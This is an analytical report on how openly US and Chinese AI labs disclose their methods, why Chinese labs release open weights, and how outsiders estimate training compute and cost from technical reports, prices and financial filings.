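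Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public does, but they usually need the developer's permission to publish what they find. For example, the non-profit METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic withheld much of the key evidence from the published version.

### Scores on the Transparency Index

The most thorough comparison of company disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and compute), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

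Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent each company its scores and gave it a chance to respond.

The table shows five companies' total scores and the percentage of indicators each company satisfied on selected topics. The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

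| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score (out of 100) | 32 | 26 | 35 | 46 | 41 |
| How the company acquired its data | 17% | 17% | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Compute | 44% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Basic model information | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
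| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 71% | 57% | 43% |

Both Chinese companies have lower total transparency scores than all three US labs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary, describes them as scoring poorly despite their open weights. But the total includes many items that don't help estimate how a model was made, such as whether the company protects whistleblowers.

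The Chinese labs were more transparent about how they built their models, though even DeepSeek satisfied only 10 of the 30 indicators in the table's four topics on data, compute and basic model information. Alibaba satisfied 7, Google 5, Anthropic 4 and OpenAI 1. The US labs were more transparent about risk, though Google did no better than DeepSeek.

Small differences in the totals mean little. OpenAI and Google prepared their own reports for the Index, while the researchers compiled the reports for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic from public documents. Responding to the initial scores also raised the companies' totals, by nearly ten points on average. OpenAI's three-point lead over DeepSeek could easily come from the effort OpenAI put into the process.

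The scores are also getting old. DeepSeek satisfied four compute indicators, including the duration of the training run, the hardware and the allocation of compute inside the company. Its V4 report omits the first two, so DeepSeek would probably score lower on compute today. The Index also doesn't cover Moonshot.

Developers that release open weights scored higher on average, largely because of IBM, which scored 95, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that openness about data is still rare. It examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

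IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But its model was small, with a reported total cost of only $10 million, so IBM had fewer valuable secrets to protect than OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute were the least open about how much they used. This makes the frontier especially hard to estimate, because the least data is available on the models that matter most.

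None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, which makes their benchmark scores harder to trust. OpenAI disclosed more about this in its 2023 GPT-4 report. It published checks for exam questions in the training data and admitted that part of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had been included by mistake.

### Who gets credit for ideas

Unequal disclosure also distorts judgements about which country is more inventive. Recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot describe new attention designs, optimizers and training methods, while US labs publish almost nothing comparable about GPT-6.2 or Claude. Readers could conclude from this difference in disclosure alone that most new ideas now come from China.

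Suppose two labs each discover ten useful methods in a year, with no overlap. The open lab publishes eight of its methods and the closed lab publishes one. The closed lab can then use 18 methods, its own ten plus the eight published ones, while the open lab can use only 11. But anyone counting publications would think the open lab was eight times as inventive.

These numbers are invented, and good figures on how much each lab publishes are hard to find. National figures are available, but they include universities and don't show what share of their discoveries OpenAI or DeepSeek publish. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, for example, found that China produced about 23% of the world's AI papers in 2023, more than any other country, while US institutions had the most papers among the 100 most cited.

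At least one US lab appears to have cut back on publishing its research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Under such a policy, Google might well have held back its 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

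Reasoning models show how credit can go to whoever publishes a method first. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, and published its results but not the training recipe. DeepSeek published a recipe with R1 four months later, and much of the field learned the method from that paper. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If so, a count of published methods would credit DeepSeek with ideas that OpenAI had discovered earlier.

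Secrecy can also make a closed lab look cleverer than it is. Before DeepSeek released R1, many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on elaborate search or on a separate model that graded each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both approaches without much success, and that fairly simple reinforcement learning had worked. OpenAI's method is still not public, but the guesses had probably made o1 seem harder to match than it was.

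Many ideas have moved between the US and China. Researchers at Google DeepMind described a form of on-policy distillation in 2023, and Alibaba used the technique for Qwen3. The American start-up Thinking Machines wrote about it in October 2025 and credited the Qwen team's work. DeepSeek used it to merge V4's specialists. The Muon optimizer came from Keller Jordan, a researcher in the US who later joined OpenAI. Moonshot then worked out how to use Muon for very large models, and DeepSeek used it for most of V4.

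American developers have also adopted ideas from China. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same problem several times and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Nvidia and Ai2, which publish their methods, both say in their papers that they have used it. If OpenAI or Anthropic used GRPO, outsiders would not know unless someone at the company told them.

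In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had built it on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users found out only because a model name leaked, and Cursor confirmed it. A borrowed training method would leave no such label, so US labs have probably used Chinese ideas in more cases than are known.

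## Why Chinese labs publish and US labs do not

The leading AI labs disclose less about how they build their models than the labs trailing them do. This looks like the reverse of the usual pattern, in which companies advertise their good work and keep quiet about their bad work. The two groups' different incentives explain most of it.

### What disclosure theory predicts

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published what is now economists' standard argument about when sellers reveal the quality of their products. It assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check what they say. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that a silent seller is average, at 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by disclosing its quality. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller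 has nothing to gain. Buyers end up knowing every seller's quality, even though disclosure is voluntary.

If disclosure is costly, the process stops earlier. Say it costs a lab 10, in staff time and in ideas that rivals can copy. A lab of quality q is worth q − 10 to itself if it discloses. If it and every lab below it stay silent, buyers value each of them at the group's average, q/2. The lab that is indifferent between the two satisfies

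q − 10 = q/2

which gives q = 20. Labs above 20 disclose, and the weakest fifth stay silent. A lab of quality 60 nets 50 by disclosing, against 10 if it joined the silent group. A lab of quality 15 would net only 5, so it keeps quiet.

Taken literally, this would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the worst labs in the world. The model goes wrong here because it treats a technical report as the only way to prove quality. A lab can sell access through an API instead, and evaluators can then test the model without learning how the lab trained it. If an API proved quality at a cost of 2, the lab of quality 60 would net 58 that way and only 50 by publishing. (Since customers pay for an API, the real cost may well be negative.)

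Leading labs also have more to lose by publishing. If Anthropic published the full recipe for Claude Fable 5.2, every rival could copy the parts it had not yet worked out. A lab six months behind has fewer secrets that the leaders lack. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that American labs have strong reasons to guard their training know-how, infrastructure and data composition as trade secrets, because their advantage depends on them. Leading US labs also face pressure from investors. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce.

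American labs also cite safety, which is a serious reason to withhold weights because a developer can't recall them once they are released and users can strip out the safeguards. Parameter and token counts would help competitors far more than criminals, so safety is a much weaker reason to withhold them.

US labs' silence is fairly easy to explain, but Chinese labs' openness is harder, because they too can prove the quality of their models through an API. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3, which ranked second on one independent index and third on another before its weights came out, according to Nathan Lambert's July 2026 essay on the model. Moonshot released the weights anyway, so it must have wanted something that an API couldn't provide.

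### Proving who built the model

Investors can use an API to test how good a model is, but not to find out who trained it. A start-up could pass its users' questions to Claude and relabel the answers, or sell access to a lightly modified Llama, and an investor would struggle to tell. Cursor's customers had the same difficulty with Composer 2. Some outside observers therefore think that little-known Chinese labs publish weights and detailed reports to show that they trained their models themselves.

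Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect its architecture. In November 2023, developers examining the files of Yi-34B, a model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, noticed that it used the architecture of Meta's Llama with two components renamed. 01.AI had trained its own weights and agreed to restore the original names. Nobody outside the company would have discovered the renaming if the model had been available only through an API.

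This explanation comes from outsiders. The developers don't give it in their interviews, though few companies would volunteer that people suspected them of fraud. This motive probably mattered more in 2023 than it does now. Few people today think DeepSeek or Moonshot is reselling someone else's model, and the newer accusations are about distillation.

### Reaching customers abroad

The developers say they want attention. Kellogg (2025) shared a translated post by a developer of Moonshot's Kimi K2, who listed reputation as the first reason for opening the model and thought a closed K2 would have drawn far less discussion. In May 2026 a Moonshot researcher told a visitor that without open source "no-one knows who we are", according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Moonshot also needed attention at home. Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025)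 described K2's release as the company's attempt to win back its position in the Chinese market.

A lab with few chips has another reason to release its weights, because it can't serve everyone who wants its model and other companies can then serve it on their own hardware. Lambert reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching K3. On July 27, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot may receive some of that revenue, because its licence requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with it.

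Open weights also help with trust. Many Western companies would hesitate to send their source code or customer records to a server in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Lambert, who has followed the Chinese labs for years, thinks they originally opened their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

The strategy seems to have worked. In July 2026, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. This ranking overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who like to switch between models, and many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies.

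Labs that give their weights away can still charge for running the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions. DeepSeek's largest source of revenue is business customers, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that they must be paying for the API, since DeepSeek's licence lets them run the models themselves for free. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated that R1 would bring in $562,027 a day, or 545% more than the cost of serving it, if all users paid R1's API price. But DeepSeek's app was free, and the company said that its actual revenue was much lower.

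### Researchers, recruitment and the split at Moonshot

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his best-known defence of openness to a Chinese business publication in July 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated it. Liang argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes this quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw a team that kept learning as the lasting advantage. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that researchers enjoyed seeing others follow their work, and that the company gained respect and became more attractive to join.

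DeepSeek disclosed less about V4's training than about V3's, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lab loses nothing by publishing. But the point about recruitment is plausible. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert's account of a visit in May 2026, reports that students make up a large share of the core contributors at Chinese labs. A student who may later apply for jobs elsewhere benefits from being named on a widely read paper.

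Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* adds that Chinese labs have unusually close ties to universities, where researchers share their work by default. These ties can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google also hired heavily from universities, and their researchers published freely for years before the companies became more secretive.

Open release also gets a lab some free engineering from outsiders. A K2 developer wrote that within 24 hours of the model's release, outsiders had adapted it to run on Apple computers and made a compressed version, work Moonshot didn't have the staff to do. The developer also argued that open models have to meet higher standards because strangers will run them without the lab's help.

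The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that technicians at Moonshot told a visiting analyst that the research team favoured open source because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. This evidence is thin because the technicians were describing their colleagues' views. It also comes from the same tour as the Interconnects and Lingua Sinica accounts, so the three are not independent, and Lingua Sinica cautions that the hosts were trying to make a good impression.

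Still, one would expect a split between researchers and marketers, because researchers gain reputation and outside help from publishing while the marketing team loses customers to the seven other providers. If the split is real, Moonshot could stop publishing because the marketing team prevailed, even if its models compared with the American ones just as they did before.

Liang discussed the subject again in a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Wu (2026) gives an annotated English version in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. In the transcript, Liang sees no benefit in closing DeepSeek's models and says that even the strongest one "may also be open-sourced". He is also relaxed about competitors serving the models, because running such large models cheaply is very difficult.

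The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording behind it. The recording is probably genuine, since the state-owned outlet Yicai reported the same remarks, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fan and Li (2026) also report, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments spread.

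Liang was speaking to DeepSeek's investors and had good reason to tell them that openness wouldn't hurt revenue. The word "may" also makes the promise weaker than in 2024, when Liang said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed. Translation could account for the difference, but the weaker wording fits DeepSeek's later policy of possibly withholding its most capable models.

### Publishing to shrink a rival's prize

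A less friendly explanation is that a lab that is behind publishes to hurt the leader. In "Publish or Perish" (2000), the law professor Gideon Parchomovsky considered a similar tactic in patent races. An inventor can only patent something new and non-obvious compared with what is already public. A firm that expects to lose the race can therefore publish its partial results, which may make the leader's invention unpatentable.

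For example, suppose a patent is worth 100, and the leader has an 80% chance of getting it and the firm behind has a 20% chance. Their expected earnings are 80 and 20. If the firm behind publishes enough to make the invention unpatentable, both firms can sell it in competition and earn, say, 30 each. The firm behind gains 10 by publishing, and the leader loses 50.

The analogy with AI is loose because no patent is at stake. OpenAI can sell GPT-6.2 Astra no matter what DeepSeek publishes, and it can use DeepSeek's methods to improve its next model. Publishing a method therefore helps the leader, whereas in Parchomovsky's case it prevents the leader from getting a patent.

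Published weights can still reduce what closed labs earn, because they give customers a cheaper alternative. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong. Lambert argues that strong open models cut the closed labs' profit margins, leaving them less to spend on future models and making it harder to raise money. But Lambert doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. They can also charge a premium again each time they release a model that is clearly better than the open ones.

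It is harder to show that Chinese labs publish in order to do this damage. Interconnected thinks the motive was there from the start. On this view, opening a model is a well-tried way to catch up while eroding the leader's advantage, and Meta released Llama for the same reason. Liang disagrees, at least about DeepSeek. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that the company had started China's price war by accident, and in the leaked transcript Liang says that DeepSeek doesn't want to be anyone's rival. (Liang also tells the investors that not everyone wants DeepSeek to succeed, because it has harmed many people's interests.)

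The motive makes more sense for companies that mainly sell something other than models. Alibaba rents out computing power, so cheap and popular models bring it cloud customers. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, Alibaba's Zhou Jingren describes the open Qwen models and the company's paid cloud platform as parts of one business. Nvidia's open models help it sell chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly sell access to their own models, so a fall in the price of AI hurts them as well as OpenAI, and lower American profits look more like a side effect of their publishing than a goal.

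### Official encouragement

The Chinese government supports open source, and some American observers treat the labs' releases as state strategy. Luong writes that China has gone "all in" on open AI with sustained state support, but leaves open whether this is a real preference or an adaptation to the shortage of chips. The Strategist traces this support to the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021, which encouraged institutions to open their code. In July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

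Observers disagree about what Xi meant. Lambert took the speech as a direct commitment to open-source AI. The Strategist's analyst points out that the phrase is an old slogan that also covers research, data and software, and that a statement from the same conference told governments to respect companies' choices. The second reading seems better because it fits the wording and explains why Alibaba felt free to keep Qwen4-Max closed four months later.

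The timing also suggests that official support did not start the practice. DeepSeek was publishing its models two years before Xi's speech, and Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI by a senior Chinese leader. Interconnects reports that visitors on the May 2026 tour heard a lot about government help but saw no sign of top officials steering technical decisions. Much of the aid Luong lists, such as cheap electricity for data centres, would be just as useful to a closed lab. Liang told investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek any money.

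ByteDance is the best test of whether commercial position or government policy explains why Chinese labs publish. It works under the same government and hires from the same universities as DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it keeps its best models closed. Its chatbot, Doubao, is the most popular in China, with 345 million monthly users according to Lingua Sinica, so it doesn't need to give models away to get noticed. Official encouragement has probably made it easier for labs to stay open, and it may have influenced individual decisions. The Strategist's analyst thinks Xi's speech is the likely reason Alibaba promised that same week to open Qwen3.8. But commercial position, not government policy, explains the difference between ByteDance and Moonshot.

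### What publication says about rank

Most of these motives are stronger for a lab that is behind, because it has fewer secrets to lose, less revenue to protect and more need of attention. Publication is therefore some evidence that a lab is behind, though the record of who published, and when, weakens that evidence.

OpenAI had the strongest known language model both when it published GPT-3's training details and when it withheld GPT-4's. But by the time of GPT-4, more money was at stake and more companies were trying to catch up. In a 2016 email that the company later released, co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already written that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right approach in the meantime because it helped with recruitment.

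OpenAI then became somewhat more open again. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Although the company had not fallen behind overall, it had very little presence among open models, where Chinese labs were gaining users, and it could enter that market without giving away its best work.

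Meta opened Llama in 2023, when it was behind. It could give the model away because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. By late 2025, Luong notes, reports suggested that Meta might keep its next flagship closed. Meta had become more secretive while still behind, which doesn't fit a simple rule that labs publish when they are behind and stop when they lead.

In Lambert's rough ranking of eight labs in July 2026, the two labs whose listed models were open or about to be, Moonshot and Z.ai, came third and fifth. Labs with closed models took the other six places, with Meta, Google and Alibaba in the last three. An observer who knew only that a lab was open could have inferred that it wasn't in the top two, but very little else about its rank. This is one person's list on one date, and Google and Alibaba have both released stronger models since.

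Publication seems to depend more on whether a lab needs help reaching users than on how good its models are. A Chinese lab that took the lead would have more reason to stop publishing, because its methods would be more valuable to rivals. But it might still be short of chips, and foreign customers might still distrust its servers, so it could reasonably keep releasing weights.

These motives also don't require a lab to publish its best model. Interconnects describes Chinese labs as practical about openness and not committed to releasing everything they build. It notes that companies such as the delivery service Meituan can release a general model while keeping private the versions tuned for their own products. A lab can attract users, recruits and free engineering with any model better than the other open ones, even if it has a stronger unreleased model.

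## Estimating training compute and cost from unequal disclosures

DeepSeek publishes the two numbers that outsiders need to estimate roughly how much computing a model's training took, so the estimate requires only simple arithmetic. Neither number is available for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders have to work backwards from prices, electricity use and financial filings. These methods measure different things, but many claims about how cheaply Chinese labs train their models come from comparing the results.

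### Six operations per parameter per token

The earlier estimate for V4-Pro used the standard rule for pre-training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. That takes about four more, two to pass the error back to the layer before and two to work out how the weight should change.

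For DeepSeek-V3 the rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

which is about a third of the 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as passages get longer. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on passages of about 4,000 tokens, for which attention adds roughly 10–15%. The rule also omits reinforcement learning, failed runs and small experiments, because D counts only the tokens in the successful pre-training run.

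V3's 2.664 million pre-training GPU-hours, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), allow a check. Dividing the compute by that time gives

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations per second per chip

An H800 can do about 990 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit number format, and twice that in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. The chips therefore ran at between a sixth and a third of their top speed, which is normal for a large run. DeepSeek's figures would have been impossible if they had implied 3,000 trillion operations per second per chip, because an H800 can't run that fast in either format.

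This shows only that the figures are plausible, since DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the GPU-hours and could have understated them together. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a slightly more independent check. Assuming the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, its formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training.

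Other developers' figures give similar speeds. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites Meta's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million for Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute by the rule | Reported GPU-hours | Operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
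| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66M (H800) | 340 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84M (H100) | 340 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | about 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6M (H200) | 290 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | none published | unknown |

At V3's speed, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly $16 million at $2 an hour. At Apertus's speed, it would have taken 9.3 million. These are inferences that *DeepSeek-V4* neither confirms nor denies, and they assume chips of the H800's generation. If DeepSeek used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as the Trump administration official alleged, each chip would have done at least twice as much per hour, and the total could be under 4 million GPU-hours.

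Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate, even though anyone can download the model, because outsiders don't know how many tokens it was trained on. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁵, more than twice as many.

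### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's widely cited cost figure of $5.576 million consists of $5.328 million for pre-training, $0.238 million for training the model to handle longer passages, and $0.01 million for post-training. The total is roughly what it would have cost to rent the chips for someone who already knew exactly what to run.

DeepSeek's published cost assumes rented chips, but the company used its own cluster. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure, before any spending on servers, networking or buildings. During post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the $0.01 million listed for post-training excludes the cost of making that model.

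DeepSeek's caveat about earlier research travelled less well than the number. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes how investors took the low reported costs as news about how many chips the world would need. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between the close on January 24, 2025 and the close on January 27. (Taboga is careful not to blame the whole fall on DeepSeek, since companies were also reporting earnings.)

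Academic reviews also cite the number. *LLMs4All* (2025) compares it with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. These comparisons are better than most because both figures are meant to be the cost of training a model. But GPT-4's training methods and hardware were more than two years older than V3's, and OpenAI never published the GPU-hours for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

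Even when GPU-hours are public, cost estimates depend heavily on the assumed price per hour. Taboga cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train, which would be 30 times the cost of V3. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost $62 million, or 11 times the cost of V3. Using the same hourly price for both models therefore reduces the estimated cost ratio by nearly two-thirds.

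OpenAI also has a cheap model by this accounting. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for the open-weight gpt-oss. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3's cost. Nobody took this for the cost of OpenAI's research, presumably because everyone knew OpenAI was spending billions. DeepSeek's other spending was much less visible.

### Total spending at the Chinese labs

Two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These accounts are better evidence of spending than a technical report, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, extracted the main figures and compared them with Anthropic's for 2025. All figures are in millions of dollars.

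| | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) | Anthropic (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| Computing for research and training | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Computing for customers | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | included below |
| Everything else | 86 | 48 | 2,900 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

The figures in Anthropic's column are less reliable than the others because they come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. Epoch calls its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

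MiniMax's disclosures show most clearly how a headline training cost compares with a company's computing budget. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for three weeks, at a stated cost of $0.53 million. In the first nine months of 2025, the year it released M1 (in June), it spent $142 million on computing for research and training, about 270 times as much. The comparison is partly unfair because the $0.53 million covered only one stage. MiniMax had first trained the underlying model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $3.4 million by the six-operations rule and V3's speed. Even with this added, M1 accounts for less than 3% of the $142 million. The rest went to other models (MiniMax also makes video and speech generators), experiments and undisclosed runs.

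DeepSeek is private and has published no such accounts. The best-known outside estimate is from SemiAnalysis, which in January 2025 put the cost of the servers available to DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, at about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but it isn't the cost of V3 either, because servers last for years and these also did other work, including High-Flyer's. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, so it deserves much less confidence than the MiniMax and Z.ai accounts. But if DeepSeek's budget was at all similar to those companies' budgets, it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, or not much less, on research computing in 2024.

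### Working backwards to the closed models

Price and speed are the most accessible clues to a closed model's size. Chips must read a model's active weights from memory to produce each token, so a model with more active parameters tends to be slower and more expensive to run. An analyst can estimate a closed model's size by scaling from the price and speed of an open model whose size is known.

Estimating a closed model's size from its speed or price works badly in practice. In Taboga's table of July 2026 models, Kimi K3 produces 32.9 tokens per second and costs $15 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 produces 73.4 and costs $50. Scaling from K3's 104 billion active parameters gives Fable 5 about 47 billion by speed and about 350 billion by price. The price includes Anthropic's profit margin, and the speed depends on the chips and on how many users share them, probably a large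 number for Moonshot in July. Price is unreliable even between open models. K3 cost about seven times as much per output token as DeepSeek R1 had, with under three times the active parameters. Even with a perfect estimate of a model's size, we still wouldn't know how many tokens its developer trained it on.

Another approach starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

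These inputs are also uncertain. The Information reported that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 77,000 of its TPU v4 chips, while SemiAnalysis's account implied about 57,000. The length of a training run and the speed of the chips are usually guesses as well.

Company statements are more useful for estimating a lab's total computing capacity than the compute used to train any one model. OpenAI has reported using about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, each with a 90% confidence interval. It separately estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But OpenAI also uses this capacity to serve around a billion people. In principle, 1.7 million H100s could complete all of V3's pre-training GPU-hours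 in under two hours, so the size of the fleet puts almost no upper limit on the size of a training run.

Executives at closed labs occasionally disclose details about a particular model. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to that model. If "a few" means two to five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly four to nine times as much to train as V3. Amodei was arguing that V3 was about as cheap as the general fall in training costs would predict, and he had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, his figure is one of the few from a closed US lab that is similar in scope to DeepSeek's.

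### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's IPO filings, which began with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, are now the best evidence on a closed lab's spending. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to the estimate in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

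Anthropic's compute spending is growing quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, gives nearly $10 billion for the third, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

These dollars are hard to convert into operations because the price of computing keeps changing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending was on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than similar computing under its multi-year deals. Anthropic's computing power therefore probably grew less than its computing bill.

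The filing does at least give an upper bound on the models' training compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and V3's training speed, the whole $8.945 billion would buy about 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 500 times the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro. A Claude model trained entirely within those six months can't have used much more than that unless Anthropic paid far less for compute, and it could easily have used a hundredth as much.

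OpenAI's accounts are known only secondhand. The writer Ed Zitron reported its audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

### How wide the error ranges are

Training compute is often difficult to estimate, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills gaps in its database of models. Epoch grades its confidence in each entry. "Confident" means that it expects the true value to be within a factor of about three of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of thirty. A "likely" estimate of 10²⁶ operations therefore covers 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. The estimate for DeepSeek's V3 is probably accurate to within 20%, provided that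 DeepSeek reported the number of training tokens honestly.

Epoch estimates that the original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If that is right, DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, a far better model, with less than half the compute OpenAI used in 2022. Some of that gain came from DeepSeek's own work, but much of it came from progress across the field, and closed labs have also had four years to become more efficient.

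For some models, analysts fall back on test results. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it looked for ones that scored at least as well as models already known to have passed that level, then estimated their compute as best it could. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but analysts can't use compute estimates inferred from scores to show which lab gets better scores from the same compute, because those estimates already assume how scores relate to compute.

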